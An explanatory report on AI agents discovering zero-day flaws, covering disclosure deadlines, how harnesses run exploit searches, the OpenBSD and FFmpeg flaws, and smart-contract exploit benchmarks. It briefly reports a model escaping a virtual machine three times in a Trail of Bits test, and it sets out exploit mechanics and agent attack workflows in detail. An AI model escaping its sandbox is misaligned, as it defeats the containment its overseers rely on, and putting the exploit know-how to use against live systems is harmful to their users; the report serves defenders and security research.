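# Zero-day discovery by AI agents in deployed software: what it means for defenders who test systems before release

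## What is a zero-day, and how is software tested before release?

A zero-day is a software flaw that the developers do not know about and for which no fix exists. The name refers to the zero days they have had to repair it. Finding one used to be slow, specialist work. Google's Project Zero, a team that does little else, found only a few flaws a year in many of the programs it studied. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several a week in some of those programs, and attributed the change to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

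A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do what its developers meant to prevent. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not security flaws. An exploit is a program or sequence of actions that uses a flaw to do harm. A proof of concept is an input or script that shows someone could trigger the flaw, without necessarily doing any damage. A publicly known flaw is called an n-day for as long as some systems run without the fix.

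### The life of one flaw

NSS is the cryptography library inside the Firefox browser. When a browser and a server open an encrypted connection, they first agree on a set of optional features, called extensions, and NSS keeps a list of them. Until 2026 the list had room for 22 entries, but the library supported 23 extensions. If a connection used all of them, NSS would write the last entry past the end of the list, into memory used for something else.

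Mistakes like this often enter a program without anyone writing an obviously bad line. One programmer sets a limit that is correct at the time, and another, perhaps years later, adds a feature without raising the limit. The program still compiles, and ordinary connections still work because they use fewer extensions than the maximum.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the flaw, which is now listed on the public dashboard where Anthropic tracks what its models find in open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). The next step is triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. Anthropic passes many of its findings to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce each one and rate its severity. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes a similar step, in which a security engineer reviews whatever an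 automated system has found, and the report usually includes steps to reproduce the flaw. For NSS, a proof of concept would be a connection that uses all 23 extensions while the program runs under a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program and reports when it misuses memory. An exploit would have to do much more, turning that one stray write into some control over the browser.

The report then goes privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project, who are often volunteers. They write a fix, or patch. The first patch sometimes fails. The widely used logging library Log4j, for example, needed further updates after the first repair of its 2021 flaw, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). When the fix and a description come out, the flaw usually receives a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. The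 NSS flaw is CVE-2026-6772.

A published fix protects only users who have installed it. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, described an earlier delay, when a component's developers have a fix ready but the makers of products containing that component have not yet passed it on. Attackers exploit these delays. In April 2026 the Xint Code team published Copy Fail, a flaw in nearly every version of Linux since 2017, which it had found with a one-hour AI scan. Within days Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

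A flaw that has been privately reported but not yet published fits neither label well, because the developers know about it and the public does not. Many flaws are now in that state. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Coordinated disclosure means telling developers about a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or a deadline. The deadline is contested. Project Zero's researchers had let developers choose the date for over a decade, and Google Project Zero (2019) described the results as poor because many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore set a limit of 90 days, with two weeks' grace if a fix was nearly ready. By July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before a fix reached users.

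Other organisations adopted the 90-day period. Most also waited after a fix before giving technical details, so that users could update first; Project Zero waited 30 days and Anthropic 45. In November 2026 both changed their rules. Under Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a flaw that the developer repairs on day 47 now becomes public on day 90, the same day as an unrepaired one. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens both the company's initial period and its wait after a fix. Before these changes, the outlier was the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports between finders and developers since 1988. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 45 days in all.

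| Who reports the flaw | When details go public, December 2026 | Change to come |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days after the report, fixed or not | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days after the report, or about 45 days after a fix | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, 30 after a fix |
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the first report, fixed or not | – |
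| OpenAI | No fixed date; usually when the developer agrees | – |

Google and Anthropic both cut the period to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. Anthropic now sees more cases of separate finders reaching the same flaw. The Decoder describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The wait after a fix was based on the assumption that attackers need days or weeks to work out the flaw from its patch. With help from a language model, Anand did this in 30 minutes for a patch to React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Silvanovich considers zero a reasonable, if imperfect, estimate of the time attackers need.

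An obvious objection to publishing an unrepaired flaw is that attackers can then use it. Project Zero used to answer that turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much effort that anyone able to do it would have had other flaws to use anyway. That argument is weaker when exploits take little effort to write, and Silvanovich accepts that cutting the deadline immediately could have harmed users, so the new limits are being phased in. Others doubt that developers can keep up. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out and give up. Project Zero has a good record under the 90-day rule, but most of it dates from years when developers received far fewer reports, so it doesn't show whether they can keep up now.

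### The checks developers ran before AI agents

A flaw that a team catches before release never enters this sequence. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists static analysis, dynamic testing and manual review as the traditional ways to look for flaws. Teams that can afford them add paid audits and bug bounties.

In code review, a second programmer reads each change before it goes into the product. Unlike a simple tool, a reviewer can consider what the code is for. But reviewers mostly see the lines that changed, so they may approve a 23rd extension without looking at the line, perhaps in another file, that sets the limit at 22.

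Static analysis examines code without running it, searching for dangerous patterns or tracing where untrusted data can flow. It can check code that almost never runs, where old mistakes survive. But it also raises false alarms, and developers who see many of them tend to dismiss later warnings. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no tool can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way, so designers must choose between warning too often and missing problems.

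Fuzzing runs a program on a large number of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so a fuzzer's findings are easy to confirm. But fuzzers can miss bugs in code that is hard to reach. If some code runs only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Fuzzers have techniques for this simple case, but fewer for a long chain of conditions. They can also miss bugs that don't cause a crash. Sanitizers help detect memory errors, but neither tool will detect that a program pays out the wrong sum.

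In a paid audit, a team hires outside specialists to study one version of its software for a few days or weeks. Good auditors find design mistakes that tools miss. The audit covers only that version, and may not cover how the team later configures it. In March 2025 an attacker stole from a smart contract, WebKeyDAO, by exploiting wrongly set parameters, a kind of mistake that auditors can easily miss if they only read the code.

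Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's bounty scheme for its own products requires a working proof of concept, and Anthropic may close unverified reports from scanners or AI. Bounties draw on far more people than any audit, but they mostly study software already on sale, so the flaws they find have been open to attackers since release. They also favor software that offers rewards, and several people may report the same flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports to its bounty scheme at 15 times the 2023 level.

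### Why smart contracts are a special case

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money according to rules in its code. It is stored on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who tested AI agents on smart contracts, compare the services built on these contracts to PayPal, except that software handles every transfer, trade and loan without a human intermediary.

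An attacker can take money directly through a flaw in a smart contract, but still has to find a way to profit from a flaw in a browser. Suppose three people own equal shares of a pool of 10 tokens, and the contract deals only in whole tokens. Each share is worth 3.33 tokens. Rounding down pays each person 3 and leaves one over. Rounding up pays each person 4, or 12 in total, and the extra two come out of somebody else's deposit. Rounding in the wrong direction, in much more complicated arithmetic, let an attacker take more than $120 million from users of the exchange Balancer in November 2025. Such a mistake needn't crash the program, so ordinary fuzzing would miss it unless somebody had specified which sums to check.

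Anyone can also copy the compiled program from the blockchain, and many teams publish the readable source code. Xiao and colleagues found verified source code for 23,500 of 39,000 recently deployed tokens traded on one blockchain in September 2025.

Flaws in a deployed contract are hard to repair because its code usually cannot change. Some teams put the money in one fixed contract that passes its instructions to a second, replaceable one, but whoever controls the replacement then has power over the money. Without this arrangement, the team cannot install a patch. It may only be able to pause the contract, if it built in a way to do so, or move the funds out before a thief does. Coordinated disclosure also assumes that somebody will receive the report, but blockchain developers are often anonymous. When agents found flaws in two live contracts, Xiao and colleagues got no reply from one developer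 and could find no way to contact the other.

Testing matters most before deployment, when smart-contract teams have an advantage over most developers. They can attack their own contract on a forked chain, a private copy of a blockchain at a chosen moment, using real prices and balances without touching real money.

### What an AI agent adds

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns a response. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, in a loop. It reads some code, runs a command, looks at the result and chooses the next step, and it may repeat this hundreds of times. The software around the model, which consists of its prompts, tools, isolated machine and checks, is called the harness.

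Given the NSS code, an agent could notice the limit of 22, count the extensions, write a test that uses all 23 and run it under a sanitizer. If the sanitizer reported nothing, the agent could look for the reason and try again. Reading the code this way resembles code review, and the repeated testing resembles fuzzing, except that the agent picks its inputs for a reason. It can also infer what the code is meant to do, for instance that a pool should never pay out more than it holds, without anyone writing the rule down first. Whether it does so reliably is an empirical question. The harness also matters for safety, because an agent with a command line can do damage. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on security agents and concluded that the field has made agents able to act before working out how to limit or audit them.

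### Two ways to score a search

The true-positive rate is the share of reported flaws that prove to be real. The detection rate is the share of the flaws present that the search finds. Take a program with 20 flaws and two agents:

| | Flaws reported | Of which real | True-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 8 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Agent B | 40 | 16 | 16/40 = 40% | 16/20 = 80% |

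A maintainer with little time would prefer agent A. A team about to deploy a contract that it can never change should probably prefer agent B despite its 24 false alarms, because agent A leaves 12 flaws for an attacker to find and agent B leaves 4.

Most published figures measure the share of reported findings that are real. By November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 6,009, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the confirmed count includes duplicates of known flaws and real flaws that the maintainers will not fix. The models had produced 37,966 candidates in all, and the reviewed ones may not be typical of the rest because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious. The true-positive rate, however high, also doesn't show what share of the flaws in those projects Claude found.

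Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many flaws a program has, and nobody knows that for real software. Researchers therefore test agents on programs with known flaws. Xiao and colleagues, for example, assembled 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Even there, the count of known flaws leaves out any that no attacker had noticed.

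## How does an AI agent search for a flaw nobody has reported?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. The same day, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how they had been using the model to search for zero-days. Their procedure is short, and other teams' designs share most of its parts.

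### From container to report

The researchers first put the program and its source code into a container, a closed-off software environment, here with no connection to the internet or other machines. This isolation matters because the agent will run its own code there. Even a virtual machine, usually a stricter barrier, may not hold a capable agent. When the security firm Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from one, it got out three times.

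Claude then ranks the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. The harness assigns each agent a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, so that many agents can work at once and are less likely to all report the same flaw.

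Each agent receives a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability in the program. It reads the code, guesses what might go wrong and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, the agent can add debugging code to find out why, then guess again. At the end of a run, the agent either states that no bug exists or submits a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the flaw.

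Running the program matters because code that looks wrong may be harmless in practice. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, describe an agent that examined a Bluetooth device's built-in software and reported an encryption flaw because the code set blank keys. The keys were blank, but when a human operator pressed the agent to check, captured radio traffic showed that the device never used that code. The agent then corrected its report.

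Anthropic finally gives the report to a second Mythos Preview agent and asks it to confirm that the flaw is "real and interesting". This removes flaws that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody. Human reviewers then check the most serious of the remaining flaws.

A model that reviews findings also rejects some real ones. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 pairings of a model with agent software on one production codebase and had each model re-examine its own reports in a separate session. The models kept 3,979 real findings and rejected another 455 that later review confirmed, about a tenth of the real findings. These counts include a flaw more than once if several models found it.

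Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors in C and C++ programs, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. Their results are weaker evidence about flaws that don't cause a crash, because the agent has no such automatic check for those.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system often used for firewalls and other core internet services, and its developers are known for their attention to security. The flaw was in its handling of TCP, the protocol most internet connections use to deliver data complete and in order.

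A computer sending data over TCP numbers the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Since 1998 OpenBSD has supported selective acknowledgement, in which the receiver can confirm separate ranges. If an OpenBSD machine has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, OpenBSD keeps a list of the holes with one entry, bytes 11 to 14.

When another acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD removes any hole that the new range fills. If the range starts beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, there is a new gap in between, so OpenBSD also adds a hole to the end of the list.

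The code checked that the end of the new range was plausible but didn't check the start. This is normally harmless because confirming bytes -5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10.

There was a second mistake. If one acknowledgement removed the only hole and also called for a new one, the code would try to attach the new hole to the entry it had just deleted. It would then write to an invalid address and crash the machine. This seems impossible, because the range would have to start at byte 11 or earlier to remove the hole in the example, and after byte 20 to add a new one.

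TCP's byte numbers have only 32 bits, so they wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and treated the result as negative if it was more than half the 32-bit range.

Suppose an odometer has only 100 values, and a difference of 1 to 49 means "later" while 50 to 99 means "earlier". Then 65 is both earlier than 11, because 65 – 11 = 54, and later than 20, because 65 – 20 = 45. The comparison normally works because genuine byte numbers are never that far apart. But without a check on the start of the range, the other computer could send any number.

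The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections. A reviewer could reasonably have passed over any one of the lines involved, because the flaw appears only when the missing check, the deleted entry and the wraparound are combined. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found it with no human help after the first request.

### Why fuzzing missed the FFmpeg flaw

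Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on and that researchers have fuzzed for years. The flaw had been there since 2010, in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. The decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. A table entry can hold numbers up to 65,535, and the decoder uses 65,535 to mean "no owner". The slice counter has no such limit. In a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice gets the number 65,535, so the decoder treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that alters real files would have to add tens of thousands to a single frame. Tracking coverage wouldn't guide it there, because slice 40,000 runs much the same code as slice 4, and, as Bajaj and colleagues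 point out, fuzzers that track coverage stop spending effort on paths that no longer lead to new code. An agent that reads the code can notice that the slice counter can reach the number reserved for "no owner". The flaw was fairly minor, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

### Why one run is not enough

The OpenBSD flaw was the most serious result of about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and about $10,000.

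Suppose that each run has a probability q of finding a particular flaw, and that the runs are independent. One run misses the flaw with probability 1 – q, and all N runs miss it with probability (1 – q)^N. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore

1 – (1 – q)^N.

With q = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this gives 1 – 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Chance per run (q) | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 3,000 runs |
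|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Someone planning a search doesn't know q, the chance that a single run finds the flaw, and a finished search reveals little about it. If exactly one of 1,000 runs found the OpenBSD flaw, q could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.00003 to 0.006. A second campaign of the same size would almost certainly find the flaw again if q were at the top of that range, but would very probably miss it if q were at the bottom.

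The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) puts the cost per finding at under $833 if there were 24 findings and under $417 if there were 48. That covers only the search, not the time spent checking the reports.

The formula also gives every run the same chance of success, but an agent working on the wrong file has little chance of finding the flaw. Say a project has 1,000 files, one of them contains a flaw, and an agent assigned to that file finds it one time in ten. One run per file gives a 10% chance of success. Using the same 1,000 runs on the 100 highest-ranked files, ten runs each, gives 1 – 0.9^10, or about 65%, provided that the flawed file is among those 100. If the ranking step leaves it out, the chance falls to almost nothing.

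Flaws also differ a lot in how easy they are to find. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), researchers had an agent write proofs of concept for 100 publicly known Linux flaws. It succeeded on 56 in the first attempt and 52 in the second. If every flaw had been equally hard, the two attempts together should have covered about 79, but they covered 63. A third attempt at the failures added one more, and further attempts added none. One run was probably enough for about 45 of the flaws, and the agent never succeeded on 36.

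Open-ended searches show a similar pattern, though rare findings keep appearing for longer. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran the same models repeatedly over 20 code repositories, looking for ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. For the two models rerun most, only 57% and 63% of one run's findings also turned up in another run. They describe a stable core of findings that nearly every run produces, plus an apparently endless supply of rare ones. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), agents searched the core of Windows without its source code. One model, Grok, found 18 new bugs with its first allotment of computation, 6 with an equal second allotment and 1 with a third. Repeating the same search yields fewer new bugs fairly quickly, so it makes sense to change the search.

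### Changing the search

Bajaj and colleagues, most of them at Arizona State University, used commercially available models and found that agents did much better when led through a sequence of steps than when simply asked to point out flaws. In their workflow, the agent first maps where data enters the target, what its components are and which outside libraries it contains. It then narrows the search to likely parts and likely kinds of flaw, proposes specific flaws and tests each one. If a test fails, the agent goes back to gather more evidence. Reporting and repair come only after this testing.

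The order of these steps can matter. In a study of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control devices, the group asked agents to describe what a driver did and guess at its flaws before examining its code in detail. Agents that skipped this step tended to fixate on common code patterns and sometimes ignored what the driver was for. Even with this step, most of the proposed flaws were false, and a human had to sort them.

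The group also combined agents with fuzzers. Linux can join several network links and broadcast each packet over all of them. It sends a copy over every link except the last, which gets the original, and then frees the original's memory. If someone added a link at a certain point during a broadcast, the code could treat two links as the last and use memory it had already freed. Fuzzers had missed this for over four years because the flaw depends on timing between two distant pieces of code, and nothing new happens until the timing is right. The fuzzer triggered the flaw after an agent picked out the related functions and directed the fuzzer towards them.

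Trail of Bits gives its agents much more freedom. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the company's engineers use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it pursues a goal until it meets a stated condition. They advise using as many words as necessary to define the result and almost none on how to reach it. "Find bugs in X" was one of their worst prompts, because the agent couldn't tell when it had finished and kept reporting trivial findings. Too much precision also failed. When they gave Codex the exact cause of a known flaw and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. When they gave it only a one-sentence description of the kind of flaw, it found many, and the engineers reported nine.

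The engineers also learned to give each agent one objective. On zlib, a widely used compression library, Codex kept returning to the same part of the code. When they added a request for broad coverage to the prompt, it pursued coverage and neglected flaws. It worked much better to have Codex choose the five most promising areas, start a separate session on each, and use a sixth session to explore the rest. They treat a run that reports no bugs as an intermediate result, and they tell Codex in the goal to keep looking. They also built a tool that records which lines Codex has read, because it tended to skip code after being told to read everything. These are practitioners' impressions, not controlled comparisons, but they come from a programme that has reported 2,055 issues across 72 codebases.

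GitHub breaks its AI security audits into small tasks and runs the same prompt on one component after another. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli explains that older models needed more prompting, but that it is possible to "overprompt" current ones and limit their creativity. His team tests prompts against each other and discards any added instruction that shows no benefit. GitHub also warns that giving the model more freedom produces more false positives than a strict list of criteria does.

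Both GitHub and Trail of Bits still start by writing a threat model, which describes what the software is for and what an attacker could control. Running commands may be a library's whole purpose, and a function that does so is an exploitable flaw only if untrusted data can reach it. An agent may not be able to infer this from the code, so the advice against long prompts seems to apply mainly to instructions about how to search, and much less to facts about the target.

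Galea Curmi and Wilde tested something close to this. They gave four models a minimal prompt, then a fuller one with a table of flaw types and guidance on false alarms, and then the fuller prompt plus a map of which functions call each other and how outside data reaches them. The numbers are confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Fuller prompt | Fuller prompt and code map |
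|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (small) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-range) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (strong, cheap) | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (strongest of the four) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The fuller prompt helped every model, which is evidence against always preferring shorter prompts. Adding the map to it helped only the smallest model. A model's results could shift by a third between runs, so the differences for GPT-5.5 may be noise. GLM-5.1's fall from 71.5 to 42.0 is less likely to be noise.

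### How much is the model, and how much the harness?

One way to study this is to run different models in the same harness. Carlini and colleagues regularly run Anthropic's models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grade the worst crash by severity. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, one in the middle grade and none in the most severe. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the two mildest grades and reached the most severe grade, complete control over what the program did next, on ten fully updated programs.

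In the Windows study, OpenAI's Sol was much better than GLM at choosing what to try. Each model ran its test machines about 13,000 times, but GLM caused 76 crashes and Sol caused 431.

Paina and colleagues instead varied the harness and measured the share of bugs found, counting only bugs that maintainers later fixed. A single session of GPT-5.6 Luna, asked to audit a whole repository, found 0.9% of them. Splitting the same code among many sessions raised that to 5.8%, and adding project background and a code map raised it to 7.6%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 0.6%, 5.3% and 7.9%. With the full harness, results ranged from 5.3% to 20.8% depending on the model and how long it reasoned. The harness therefore made a roughly tenfold difference, and the model and reasoning time together made about a fourfold one. Most of the harness's advantage came from making the agents look everywhere,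 because agents given a whole repository in a single session reported only a handful of bugs.

Running a weaker model several times can also substitute for using a stronger one, at least on narrow tasks. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), several models checked a fixed list of suspected flaws in Pillow, an image library. One run of GPT-5-mini, a small model, reported 72% to 78% of what each of three stronger models reported, about the same as its overlap with another of its own runs. Ten runs together covered 97% to 99%. The comparison included only one library and ended before anyone ran the program to confirm the findings.

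How far this extends to the hardest flaws is in dispute. AISLE, a company with its own flaw-finding system, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis Anthropic had presented. One small open model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that those models had been told which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Working those out is a large part of the problem. The OpenBSD campaign took 1,000 runs because nobody knew where the flaw was, or whether there was one.

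AISLE's reply, *System Over Model*, describes a simple pipeline of small models that scanned code without being told where to look. The pipeline detected a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, as well as new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is better evidence, although rediscovering a published flaw in code known to contain one is still easier than starting from nothing.

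In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar then tried the pipeline with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, and a rerun found it. But the pipeline also passed so many false positives that the real flaw was hard to pick out. More runs can make up for a cheap model's low q, but each run also adds false alarms, and somebody who doesn't already know the answer has to read them all.

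## Have agents found unknown flaws in newly deployed smart contracts?

Agents have found unknown flaws in newly deployed smart contracts, though the best-documented search found only two, worth less than $4,000 in total. Smart contracts suit such searches because the harness can filter out most false alarms without human review, by running the agent's exploit on a forked chain and checking whether the agent ends up with more money.

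Xiao and colleagues relied on that check in a December 2025 study, a joint project of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and the Anthropic Fellows program. They first tested agents on contracts that thieves had already robbed, then on live contracts with no known flaws.

### SCONE-bench

The researchers' benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 robbed contracts from Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a community repository of scripts that anyone can run to reproduce past thefts. Three language models were used to exclude thefts that an agent couldn't carry out, such as those that depended on a stolen key or on tricking someone. The researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed.

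For each contract, the harness starts a container with its own forked chain. The agent receives the contract's source code and balances, along with 1,000,000 units of the chain's own currency. It has a command line, tools for compiling and testing contracts, and a program that finds the best route for swapping tokens. After at most 60 minutes, the harness runs the agent's script. The attempt succeeds if the agent has gained at least 0.1 units, a threshold that excludes tiny gains from ordinary trading.

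Ten models, with eight attempts each per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulation. People had written publicly about many of these thefts before the models' training data ended, so a model might partly remember the answer. The researchers therefore counted later thefts separately, using those after 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and after 1 March 2025 for the other models. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the contracts in this later group, worth up to $4.6 million. CyberInsider reports that the group had 34 contracts, which makes the share 56%. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after 1 June 2025, worth $3.7 million.

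Some press reports give different figures. OODA Loop's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* repeats earlier wording that used March 2025 for every model, and The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025) puts the number of exploited contracts at 17.

Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million total. One of them, FPC, supplied about $3.5 million of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million, because the agent drained every trading pool that listed the vulnerable token. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw and took $1.12 million. Xiao and colleagues use this as an argument for counting money, since a plain success rate would treat the two attacks as equal. But because so few contracts dominate the total, their most quoted trend, simulated revenue doubling every 1.3 months, depends heavily on when models first exploited a couple of lucrative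 ones. The success rate, which rose from 2% to 56% within a year, is a more robust measure. Money is also a poor measure of difficulty. None of the researchers' measures of code complexity correlated with the amount stolen, which mostly reflected how much the contract held at the time.

Xiao and colleagues generalize too broadly when they conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits on their own. Their benchmark excludes thefts by stolen key, and its source is incomplete. *From Transactions to Exploits* (2026) found that about half of real incidents have no script that reproduces them. The researchers also pointed each agent at a contract they knew to be vulnerable, whereas a thief must first work out which contract to attack.

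### From 9.4 million contracts to two flaws

The second experiment removed that help. On 3 October 2025 the researchers took recent contracts on BNB Chain and filtered them:

| Filter | Contracts left | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 | – |
| Follow ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens | 73,542 | 0.8% |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 | 53% |
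| Readable source code published | 23,500 | 60% |
| At least $1,000 on exchanges to trade against | 2,849 | 12% |

The last filter matters because a thief can profit only from stolen tokens that somebody will buy. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then each made one attempt on every remaining contract, in simulation only. Both found two unknown flaws, a rate of about one flawed contract in 1,425. The exploits were worth $3,694 in all, and GPT-5's fees came to $3,476, so a thief using GPT-5 would barely have broken even.

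The first flaw was in a token that pays its holders a portion of every transaction. The developers had added a public "calculator" so that holders could estimate their reward from a possible transaction. In Solidity, the language of most such contracts, programmers mark a function `view` if it should only read data, and the compiler then rejects it if it contains code that changes data. The developers left out `view`, and the calculator credited the caller with extra tokens each time it was called.

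The agent inflated its balance this way and sold the tokens for about $2,500. In June, when more money was available to trade against, the flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000. The developers did not reply to a warning. The researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a group that responds to crypto thefts, when an anonymous white hat (a hacker who acts on the owners' behalf) recovered all the money at risk and returned it.

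The second flaw was in a service that lets anyone launch a token with one click. The contract collects trading fees on each new token and splits them between itself and a beneficiary named by the token's creator. When a creator named nobody, the contract accepted whatever address the caller supplied, so anyone could claim to be the beneficiary and withdraw the fees. It should have refused to pay out or used a default address.

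The developer of that service had left no contact details, so nobody could warn them. Four days after the agent found the flaw, somebody else exploited it and took about $1,000, which confirmed that the flaw was real outside the simulation. There is no evidence of how the thief found it.

Both flaws are easy to see once pointed out, and a careful auditor would probably have caught them. But thousands of small tokens launch without a careful audit, and here an agent examined each contract for an average of $1.22.

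### How far the result reaches

The search covered one blockchain, one type of contract and one six-month window. The ERC-20 filter removed more than 99% of the contracts, including many that run exchanges, loans or links between blockchains. The source-code filter removed another 15,500 tokens. The search also excluded older contracts, which have had years for money to build up in them. So the rate of one in 1,425 describes small, new tokens on BNB Chain and shouldn't be applied to anything else.

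The success test also counts only profit, so it would give no credit for a flaw that lets an attacker freeze other people's money without taking any. The calculator flaw lost about seven eighths of its value between June and October only because less money was available to trade against; the code did not change. If a little more money had left, the contract would have dropped out of the search or its exploit would have fallen short of the threshold, even though the flaw was still there.

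An agent may also recognise a flaw but fail to profit from it. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPoC*, gave GPT-5 the code of a token from a real theft and asked it to produce a working exploit. It recognised the flaw in all five runs, explained the cause in three and produced a working exploit in none. The flaw was in how the token handled fees, but profiting from it required a loan and a series of trades on a separate exchange contract. When the researchers added structured notes on how such tokens work, how they fail and what attackers have done before, four runs out of five succeeded. A test that measured only profit would have scored the first five runs as zero, even though each had recognised a flaw that a team about to deploy the token would want to know about.

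This experiment cannot show how many flawed contracts the agents missed, because each agent looked only once and nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts were vulnerable. On SCONE-bench, where every contract had a flaw, all ten models failed on 198 of the 405 contracts, even with eight attempts each.

Both agents found the same two flaws, but this may be because those were the easiest to find, not because there were few others. If the contracts had contained ten equally findable flaws, two independent searches that each found two would have found the same pair only once in 45 tries. However, some flaws are easier to find than others, and two language models trained on similar material probably overlook similar things.

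### Later tests with newer models

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 541 past thefts on nine blockchains, also from DeFiHackLabs, and tests finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. In the detection task, the agent got little more than a contract's address and a date, and had to name the type of flaw and the function that needed fixing. The best model, GPT-5.5, did this in 37.5% of cases. In the exploit task, the agent was given both the type and the function. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7%, where 100% would mean taking at least as much as the original thief every time.

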